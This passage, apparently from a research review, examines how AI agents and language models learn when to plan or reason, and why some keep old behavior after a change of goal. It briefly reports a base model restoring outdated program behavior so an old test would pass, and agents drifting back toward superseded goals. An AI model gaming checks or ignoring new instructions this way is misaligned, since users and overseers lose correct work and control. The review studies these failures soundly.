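With both stages, the smaller model slightly outscored the larger one at its best while writing 85% fewer tokens. It also planned less often and more briefly as training went on. Without the imitation stage, the smaller model performed worse when it was free to plan. A model that has never seen useful plans may get too little reward from planning to learn when planning helps.

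These results are good evidence that plans helped, but weaker evidence that choosing when to plan helped, because Paglieri and colleagues compared the trained planner with a model trained never to plan, and not with one trained to plan every four steps. Plans may also have been more useful for learning the game than for playing it. When they penalized the agent for each token of a plan, it planned less and its score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent had absorbed the planning into its ordinary choices of action.

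Learned control was also somewhat fragile. Early attempts to penalize frequent planning often produced agents that never planned. When training allowed the model to drift too far from its starting behavior, it planned only once, at the start of the game. *Ada-RS* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that learn when to reason before answering a question. Unless developers set the penalties carefully, these models can end up always reasoning or never doing so.

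### Charging for each token of reasoning

An early use of the value of computation to train language models dealt with single questions instead of games. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for reasoning that made the correct answer more probable and charged it for length:

reward = ln *P*(correct answer, after reasoning) − ln *P*(correct answer, without reasoning) − *γ* × number of tokens

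Here *γ* is the penalty per token. Suppose it is 0.01, and the model would answer correctly 20% of the time without reasoning. If 50 tokens of reasoning raise this to 80%, the reward is 1.39 − 0.5, or 0.89. If 100 tokens raise it to 90%, the reward is only 0.50. If the model already answers correctly 90% of the time, reasoning that raises this to 100% gains just 0.11, which the penalty for about ten tokens would cancel.

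For each question, the model generated four pieces of reasoning. The researchers kept those with a higher reward than the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. The probability of a correct answer without reasoning is the same for all four, so it cancels out of the comparison. The training therefore favors better and shorter reasoning, but it never directly compares reasoning with answering immediately. The model can still learn to reason less on easy questions, because when every attempt leads to the correct answer, the shortest one gets the highest reward.

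The researchers trained two models on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, and compared them with models trained by an older method called STaR, which keeps any reasoning that leads to the correct answer, however long it is. On average, the smaller model used 23% fewer tokens than with STaR and scored 50.1% instead of 47.4%. The larger one used 32% fewer and scored 63.5% instead of 61.9%. The margins of error for accuracy overlapped, so the safe conclusion is that the models saved tokens without becoming less accurate.

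The evidence that the models learned which questions need more reasoning is mixed. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. Under their training method, the smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% shorter under STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods. It had learned to reason more briefly, but it adjusted to difficulty no better than under STaR.

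### What later training methods changed

Later methods have mostly changed when training penalizes length. A fixed penalty per token also applies to failed attempts at hard questions, where the model may need to try more ideas. *SmartThinker* (2026) therefore penalizes only correct answers that are longer than an estimated best length for the question. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) describes a method that shortens reasoning on easy problems and lengthens it on hard ones.

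*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report on a model for scientific work, describes a similar rule. Training penalizes the length of an answer only if the answer is correct and the model already answers that question correctly often enough. With this rule, the model's answers became much shorter, while rewards during training were about the same as without it. The model sets its effort by when it stops reasoning, following tendencies it acquired in training.

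Other models learn to skip reasoning entirely on some problems. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a model that skipped it on up to 77.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a fairly easy set, and reasoned more often on problems from a harder competition. The model was more accurate when it skipped reasoning than when it reasoned, but it may have skipped reasoning on the problems that were easiest to get right, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that it chose well.

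Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to the value of computation, because some problems are too hard for more reasoning to help, and others are easy enough to need none. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that token allocations based on difficulty did not match where longer reasoning improved accuracy. Rewarding length directly also had side effects. Under a reward for short answers, one model's reasoning first became shorter and then longer again, mostly on questions it got wrong. Rewarding long answers made the extra text increasingly repetitive.

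### Separating three kinds of error

An agent that does badly on unfamiliar tasks may have a bad rule for when to plan, but it may also plan badly or act badly without planning. Researchers can separate these errors by making the agent do every task both with and without planning.

| Source of the error | What happens on unfamiliar tasks | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | The agent acts badly when it doesn't plan | Prevent planning on every task |
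| Planner | Planning leads to bad actions or wrong answers | Force planning on every task |
| Controller | The agent plans where it gains too little, or fails to plan where it would gain enough | Compare its choices with the results of both forced runs |

Suppose an agent answers 40% of unfamiliar questions correctly without reasoning and 80% with it, and we subtract 10 percentage points for the computation that reasoning uses. Always reasoning then scores 70 points and never reasoning scores 40. A controller that picks a random quarter of the questions to reason about scores 47.5, so it loses 22.5 points by reasoning too little. If the agent also answered only 40% correctly with reasoning, the planner would have failed, and the best controller would stop using it.

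Errors in the fast policy are the easiest to demonstrate. The Obelisk Team (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, trained an agent in a grid world with zombies that could hurt it, "angels" that kill zombies, and blocks that can either kill a zombie or break down a door. The agent never met all of these together until the test, when it had to use its only block to release the angels from a room. It always had three simulated attempts before its real one. As training went on, its first simulated attempt at the test task got worse, while its real attempt got better but stayed well below the maximum. Planning made up for a fast policy that was getting worse. Because the amount of planning was fixed, no controller could have caused the change.

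Errors can also come from the reasoning itself. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning became longer, because mistakes accumulated from step to step. The planner causes this decline, though a controller should still stop the reasoning before it begins.

It is harder to establish that a model stops too late. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer typically first appeared 33% of the way through one model's reasoning and 43% of the way through another's. The remaining steps were not necessarily wasted, because reaching the correct answer doesn't by itself show that it is correct. Checking it can be worthwhile in expectation even if the check ends up changing nothing.

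### Rules that fail on unfamiliar tasks

Metacontrol misgeneralization is an error in the controller, and it is a particular risk for language models because the same network processes the question and sets how long to reason. To guard against this error, Labiosa and Hanna did not give their controller raw states. But their experiments don't show how well the precaution works, because the controller was trained on the tasks that were unfamiliar to the fast policy, and the main experiments did not test the controller on tasks that were new to it.

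In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one type, each with a record of how the search program A* had solved it. The model wrote out a similar search and then a route. On new mazes of the same type, it found a valid route 80% of the time, and its search tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes built by a very different method, the length of its search was no longer related to the number of steps A* needed. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which reports on the same line of experiments, gives a correlation of only 0.02 for unfamiliar mazes.

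The model did worst on grids with no walls. It found a valid route in only 5 of 100 cases, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Stopping earlier would have saved tokens but would not have produced a good route, so the model failed at planning as well as at deciding when to stop. It had also learned when to stop by imitating A*, with no penalty for length. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how closely a problem resembles its training data more than how much computation the problem needs.

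*Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) compares JointThinking with AdaptThink, a model that learned through reinforcement learning when to reason and when to answer at once. JointThinking always answers both ways and reasons again if the answers differ. The two were about equally accurate on the kinds of mathematics AdaptThink had trained for, but AdaptThink scored 6 to 10 points lower on two tests of professional and scientific knowledge.

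A controller that reasoned too little outside mathematics would produce this pattern. However, the comparison reports only accuracy, not how often AdaptThink reasoned. Training might instead have made AdaptThink's reasoning worse on other subjects, and JointThinking may have benefited from always making at least two attempts per question. Forcing AdaptThink to reason on every question would help distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy recovered, its choices about when to reason would be at fault.

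De Sabbata and colleagues also tested their models on a broad set of questions from outside the training data. The smaller model used 36% fewer tokens than with STaR, and its score rose from 27.0% to 29.5%. The larger one used 28% fewer tokens, but its score fell from 40.2% to 36.4%. The larger model may have reasoned too little on unfamiliar questions, although the margins of error again overlapped. The smaller model reduced its token use less in subjects such as physics and engineering, which need several steps of reasoning, than in subjects that mainly require recalling facts.

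Other methods seem to carry over fairly well to new tasks. *Leash* (2025) reports that a model trained on mathematics used about 29% fewer tokens on general reasoning tests with only a small loss of accuracy, and *Think Right* (2025) also claims good results on unfamiliar kinds of task. But *Position* (2025) argues that training for efficient reasoning mostly over-trains a model for one range of problems. The successes are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. However, a model that saves tokens on average with little loss of accuracy could still reason too long about some questions and too briefly about others.

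*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both too much and too little reasoning in the same agent, with one error more common on mathematics problems and the other on tasks for general assistants. The cases of too little reasoning are less certain, because a wrong answer after brief reasoning doesn't prove that more reasoning would have corrected it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) traces some of the excess reasoning to training. Models that learn to explore at length on hard problems also become wordy on trivial ones. Similarly, people in the Stroop experiment by Bustamante and colleagues carried effortful control over to stimuli where it brought no reward.

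None of these experiments measures the controller's error separately from the other two. Labiosa and Hanna's agent would allow a clean test, because its planner has an accurate model and its fast policy can stay fixed. Researchers could train the controller at one value of *α*, the planning time per step, and then test it at another without further training. The controller's input doesn't include *α*, so it should make the same choices as before. Suppose it has learned to make a ten-step plan whenever the fast policy would need 20 actions to get equally far. At the original *α* of 0.5, the plan takes 15 units of time and saves 5. If *α* rises to 2, the plan takes 30 units, 10 more than the fast policy, and the controller will still choose it. An agent that calculated the value of computation from the current *α* would switch to the fast policy at once.

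## Whether the theory predicts when artificial agents keep old behavior after a change of goal

A controller that ignores how much time and computation planning currently takes may also miss a change of goal. Suppose a company has trained an agent to save every customer file in a shared folder, and now instructs it to keep medical details private. The agent can save the next file in the usual folder or first think about where it should go. We can use the value of computation to predict which it will do only if we know how the instruction affects the agent's estimate of the value of thinking.

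### Predictions for a new goal

Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's estimate before it thinks, that its old action is now wrong. If thinking would always reveal the right action, then

expected gain from thinking = *q* × loss from a wrong action

Suppose a wrong action loses 20 points and thinking loses 1, so the agent should think whenever *q* is above 5%. After brief training, the new instruction might raise *q* to 20%. The expected gain from thinking is 4 points, so the agent thinks. After long training, the same instruction might raise *q* to only 2%. The expected gain is 0.4 points, so the agent keeps its old behavior. If thinking lost 5 points, the briefly trained agent would keep its old behavior too.

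As with a devalued outcome, higher stakes favor thinking only if the agent has some doubt. If a wrong action loses 100 points instead of 20, the expected gain from thinking rises to 2 for the agent with long training, so it should think. If the instruction leaves *q* at zero, thinking isn't worthwhile however large the loss.

The theory therefore predicts that old behavior will persist more when training was long, when planning takes a lot of computation, or when the old action looks clearly best. However, long practice is good evidence only that an action served the old goal, not that it serves a new one. An ideal agent would base *q* on how often, in its experience, a new instruction has required a different action. If the instruction stayed the same across thousands of tasks, the agent would learn that it can ignore it, but if instructions varied, the agent would learn to read each one.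 The variety of goals in training should therefore matter at least as much as the length of training.

### Which inputs register a new goal

Suppose the goal moves to another corner of a familiar maze. The inputs to Labiosa and Hanna's controller include its own previous choice, which carries no information about the move, and the uncertainty score. If the fast policy's networks don't receive the goal as an input, the score stays low because their outputs still agree on the old route. The score may stay low even if they do receive the goal, because it never moved in training and they may have learned to ignore it.

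The controller also receives the distance to the goal, which changes at once if the agent measures it to the new location. But a longer distance doesn't mean that the fast policy will fail. The controller would get a clearer sign after a few moves, when the distance stopped shrinking. By then the agent would already have repeated its old behavior. A controller that relies on uncertainty can therefore miss a new goal because the setting is familiar.

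*MetaAct* (2026), which uses rules to block unsuitable actions by a language agent, illustrates why the rules' inputs matter. The researchers replayed 715 actions under the same rules and changed only the wording of the goal. Four rewordings that kept the meaning changed no decisions, but a change of meaning led to 22 additional blocks. These had to come from rules that read the goal, since rules that only detect repeated actions could not respond to the change.

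A language model has no separate controller to set how long it reasons, so the new instruction is available when the model makes that decision. Training may still have taught it to give the instruction little weight.

### Familiar answers to altered problems

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, changed the rules of arithmetic to see whether language models would go back to the usual ones. The nine kinds of change included making the plus sign mean multiplication, swapping two digits, and adding a constant to every result. Each model answered five sets of 405 questions. A model that ignored the change would score about 20%, because some of the usual answers were still correct by coincidence.

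| Model | 512 examples, rule not stated | Rule stated, no examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.7% | 63.5% | 72.2% |

Stating the rule helped most models more than giving them 512 examples, so the instruction influenced their answers. O'Brien and colleagues also divided the 72-billion-parameter model's errors into reversions to ordinary arithmetic and failed attempts at the new rule. As the model saw more examples, reversions generally became rarer and failed attempts more common, but swapped digits and reversed numbers still produced many reversions after 512 examples. Low accuracy under a new rule alone therefore does not show that a model has kept its old behavior.

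Models from 2026 also give familiar answers to altered problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that their responses depended more on how a problem looked than on what it required. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. For example, walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but someone going to a car wash needs to bring the car.

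In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors and should switch after the host opens a losing one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version in which switching is wrong, but several models still recommended it. The researchers also compared classic problems with disguised versions, and the models that did not reason step by step before answering did worst.

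That result fits the idea that models return to familiar answers because they think too little, although the models also differed in other ways. None of the models in *The Riddle Riddle* used extended reasoning, so the paper provides no evidence about how models decide whether to think.

Old behavior can also come from examples earlier in a conversation. A mental set is the tendency to keep using a method that worked before, even when a quicker one is available. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested three older models on 12 addition problems. Six needed a full calculation, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, and six had a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. Seeing the longer problems first did not change how many steps the models took on the shortcut problems they got right. They took three steps when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and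 one when it didn't. Haq and colleagues interpret the extra steps as a mental set, but the models may have been following the prompt. The experiment is weak evidence either way because it had only six problems in each condition.

### Reasoning that leads back to the old pattern

Too little thinking can't explain mistakes that a model makes more often when it thinks more. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found such mistakes using 164 altered problems. They added conditions to 84 competition mathematics questions so that the usual solution no longer worked, and changed 80 well-known puzzles so that the answer became simple. In one, the rabbits from Fibonacci's puzzle are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model took this to mean temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

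To separate stubbornness from misunderstanding, the researchers had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether those paragraphs took the question's conditions into account. The table shows puzzle accuracy among responses that passed this check, for models that can answer with or without extended reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without extended reasoning | Accuracy with extended reasoning |
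|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% |

The check could distort the comparison because different shares of responses pass it in the two modes. This hardly matters for Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy over all responses also fell, from 67.7% to 37.2%. It matters more in Jang and colleagues' comparison of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B solved more puzzles overall, but slightly fewer among the responses that passed. Gemini's results also show that extended reasoning does not always make a model more rigid.

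Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failed reasoning. In interpretation overload, the model switches between several readings of a simple condition. In input distrust, it treats a condition as a typing or translation error, as one model did with the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi. In partial instruction attention, it uses only some of the conditions, typically the later or more prominent ones.

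Distrusting a question is sometimes reasonable, since people who write questions make mistakes. But distrust doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because reminders to follow the question as written didn't solve the problem. Three such reminders raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 5 to 12 percentage points, leaving it below 50%.

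Limiting reasoning helped more. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 33% to 54% on the altered AIME questions but fell from 75% to 31% on the original ones. A controller that had learned from ordinary questions when to reason would reason too long on the similar-looking altered ones, which would be a case of metacontrol misgeneralization.

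The altered questions may have been easier, which would explain why short reasoning was enough, but not why longer reasoning was worse. Jang and colleagues also measured the share of paragraphs that resembled the solution to the original question more than the solution to the altered one. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, this share grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy fell sharply once the share passed about 40%.

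A model that writes a long explanation doesn't always use that reasoning to compute its answer. In one example from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Claude Opus wrote two steps of reasoning for a medical question, and removing either step left its answer unchanged. In Jang's experiment, however, the length of the reasoning affected accuracy, so the text must have had some effect on the answers.

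The models in Jang's study are several generations old, and newer ones may be less likely to keep old behavior. But *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that instructions had a limited effect on reasoning models. Even when told to choose a suitable way of reasoning, the models tended to return to their default, which favored formal logic over everyday interpretation.

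### Three ways to keep old behavior

An agent can keep its old behavior because it never starts planning, plans for the old goal, or plans correctly but doesn't follow the plan. Each failure should have a different remedy.

| Failure | What the agent does | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Not starting to plan | Takes the old action with little or no reasoning | Making it reason before it acts |
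| Planning for the old goal | Reasons about a goal that no longer applies | Correcting the goal in its reasoning |
| Planning correctly but acting otherwise | Works out the right action, then takes the old one | Carrying out its plan automatically |

When an agent keeps its old behavior after a change of goal, the value of computation directly explains this only if the agent failed to start planning. The agent might instead have planned for the old goal, which resembles the goal-directed account of human slips. It might also have planned correctly but acted against the plan, which resembles a habit strengthened by repetition.

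*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes models that chose badly between straightforward reasoning and reasoning with checking and backtracking. Their choice depended on irrelevant features of each problem's wording, so they reasoned too little on some problems and too much on others.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows how to separate a failure to start reasoning from bad reasoning. One copy of a model trained on 579 mathematical solutions about eight times each, and another trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of a set of test problems. After a short, intensive round of training on everyday instructions, neither copy started its reasoning block on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. When Sheikh opened the block for them, the copy trained on 4,480 solutions solved 94.7%, while the other solved only 59.3%.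 Not starting to reason therefore explained almost all of the decline in the copy trained on 4,480 solutions, but only part of the decline in the other. The experiment did not involve a change of goal, but the same method would work after one.

Simulated investment agents sometimes planned for a partly outdated goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), some agents had to switch goals during the task, and the researchers asked them at the end what their goal was. Agents that no longer stated the correct goal almost always described a mixture of the old and new ones, such as balancing profits against emissions. Their stated goals generally matched their behavior, so more reasoning about the same mixture would probably not have corrected the error.

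*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study of such agents, found that some models knew the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively. When the researchers reversed the goal, GPT and Gemini models followed the new one much better than Qwen and Claude models did. This suggests that how developers build or train models affects the result, but it doesn't show which aspects of building or training are responsible.

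*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of an agent's actions not matching its words. The researchers gave trained agents a new task in a situation where the old task called for a particular action. In a simulated household, one agent wrote that its task was to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer, as the old task had required.

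The agent appears to have planned correctly and then acted differently, but it had stated only the goal, not a plan. It had also learned to restate its task by imitating GPT-5.4, so it may have restated the goal as a formality, without ever starting to plan. Measuring a model's internal activity could help distinguish these explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether researchers can decode information about the goal from this activity before and after the model reasons.

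### The effects of training, stakes and thinking cost

Results from the household agents support the prediction about long training. Copies of the agents saved later in training kept the old action more often after a change of task, and attended less to the task description. The theory explains this if training taught the agents that they could choose well without reading the description. The repetition view predicts the same result without assuming any estimate of the value of thinking.

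O'Brien and colleagues found a similar effect of specialized training. After 64 examples of a new arithmetic rule, a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of questions correctly, compared with 20.4% for a version specialized in mathematics. The specialized version did no better than a model that ignored the new rule.

More training can also make an agent less likely to keep old behavior. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), two versions of a model had to change how a program behaved, but an outdated test passed only with the old behavior. The base model restored the old behavior to pass the test, while the version with further training recognized that the test was out of date. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that what an agent learns about instructions matters more than how long it trains.

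There is little evidence that higher stakes make language models think more. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), models allocated work, and the more accurate arrangement sometimes conflicted with the one people would enjoy more. All ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure used more tokens when there was a conflict, but nine of them used fewer when the stakes were high than when they were low.

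This seems to contradict the value of computation, but high stakes may have left less to think about, because accuracy may clearly outweigh enjoyment when it matters a great deal. The analysis was also exploratory and did not involve a change of goal.

Encouraging a model to try harder is a rougher substitute for raising the stakes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking imprecise measurements of each block's height. The models took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was their only task, and most built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built. The instruction did not change what the model gained from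 a better tower, so the result is weak evidence about whether models weigh that gain against the effort.

It is also unclear whether agents return to familiar solutions more when thinking takes more computation, as the theory predicts. Jang's token limit reduced such returns, but the researchers imposed it, so the model did not decide that further thinking wasn't worth the computation. Effort settings are not a good way to test the prediction either. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that they had little effect on how much two models wrote, and concluded that they mainly set an upper limit, while training determines how much a model reasons about each problem.

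### A devaluation test for agents

Many of these experiments resemble remapping more than outcome devaluation. In arithmetic, for example, a correct answer is as valuable under a new rule as under the old one.

Withdrawing a request is closer to devaluation. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), users add, delete or replace parts of a request during a conversation. The user no longer values a deleted item, but the agent has only read about it and has not had long practice producing it. If the agent fails the task, researchers need to inspect what it did to tell whether it was still pursuing the deleted item.

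*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a full devaluation experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior. An agent learns from rewards which response to make to each cue. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. Finally, both copies take a test without feedback.

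The experimenter also tests whether the agents know which outcome each response earns. Finally, the experimenter silences the pathway in each agent that links a cue directly to a response. If that pathway produced the old behavior, the agent should now act according to the outcome's new value.

The table's predictions for weak goal-directed control and excess habit come from Schulz and Scheuber. Its prediction for the value of computation follows from the theory if we assume that practice has removed the agent's doubt about its old response.

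| Explanation | When the agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome | Knowledge of outcomes | Effect of silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Impaired | Old behavior continues |
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Intact | Old behavior stops |
| Value of computation | Mainly after long training | Intact | Old behavior stops, because the agent has to plan |

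Excess habit and the value of computation lead to almost the same predictions, so the proposed experiment would not separate them. Varying the penalty for the old response and the effort that thinking takes could separate them. If the agent's estimate of the value of thinking accounts for the devaluation, the agent should plan more when the penalty is larger or thinking takes less effort. Neither change should make much difference if the old response overrides a correct plan.

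A larger penalty also has no effect if the estimate never reflects the devaluation. An experimenter could distinguish this case from excess habit by making the agent plan before every response. If it then stopped responding for the worthless outcome, the problem was its decision not to plan. If it worked out that the outcome was worthless and responded anyway, more planning would not help.

Deadlines are one way to vary the penalty for thinking longer. *Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how much reasoning improves a model's decisions when answers can arrive too late. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low reasoning effort to 91.1% at high effort. A test that used deadlines would need agents trained with a range of deadlines and penalties. Otherwise, the agents might fail to respond to deadlines and penalties only because they had never learned what these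 meant.

Silencing would be difficult in a language model, because the parts that plan and the parts that respond to cues are usually entangled. It would be easy in an agent like Labiosa and Hanna's, which has a separate planner and fast policy, but a result from such an agent might not apply to language models.

Schulz and Scheuber also warn that a language model may reproduce patterns it has read about, including descriptions of human habits. They suggest giving an untrained copy a written account of the training to see whether it behaves the same way. The warning matters most for their own question of whether an agent can be evidence about people. If a company's agent keeps its old behavior after a new instruction, the company has a problem even if the agent learned that tendency from text.

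Schulz and Scheuber report that nobody has run their experiment. They reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. Only three tested a theory against its rivals, and these concerned psychosis, depression and learned helplessness. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes but does not run a related test, in which a model learns to seek one kind of tile in a maze and avoid another before the experimenter reverses their rewards. None of the experiments on language models described here varied the length of training, the stakes and the time or effort thinking takes together after a change of goal.
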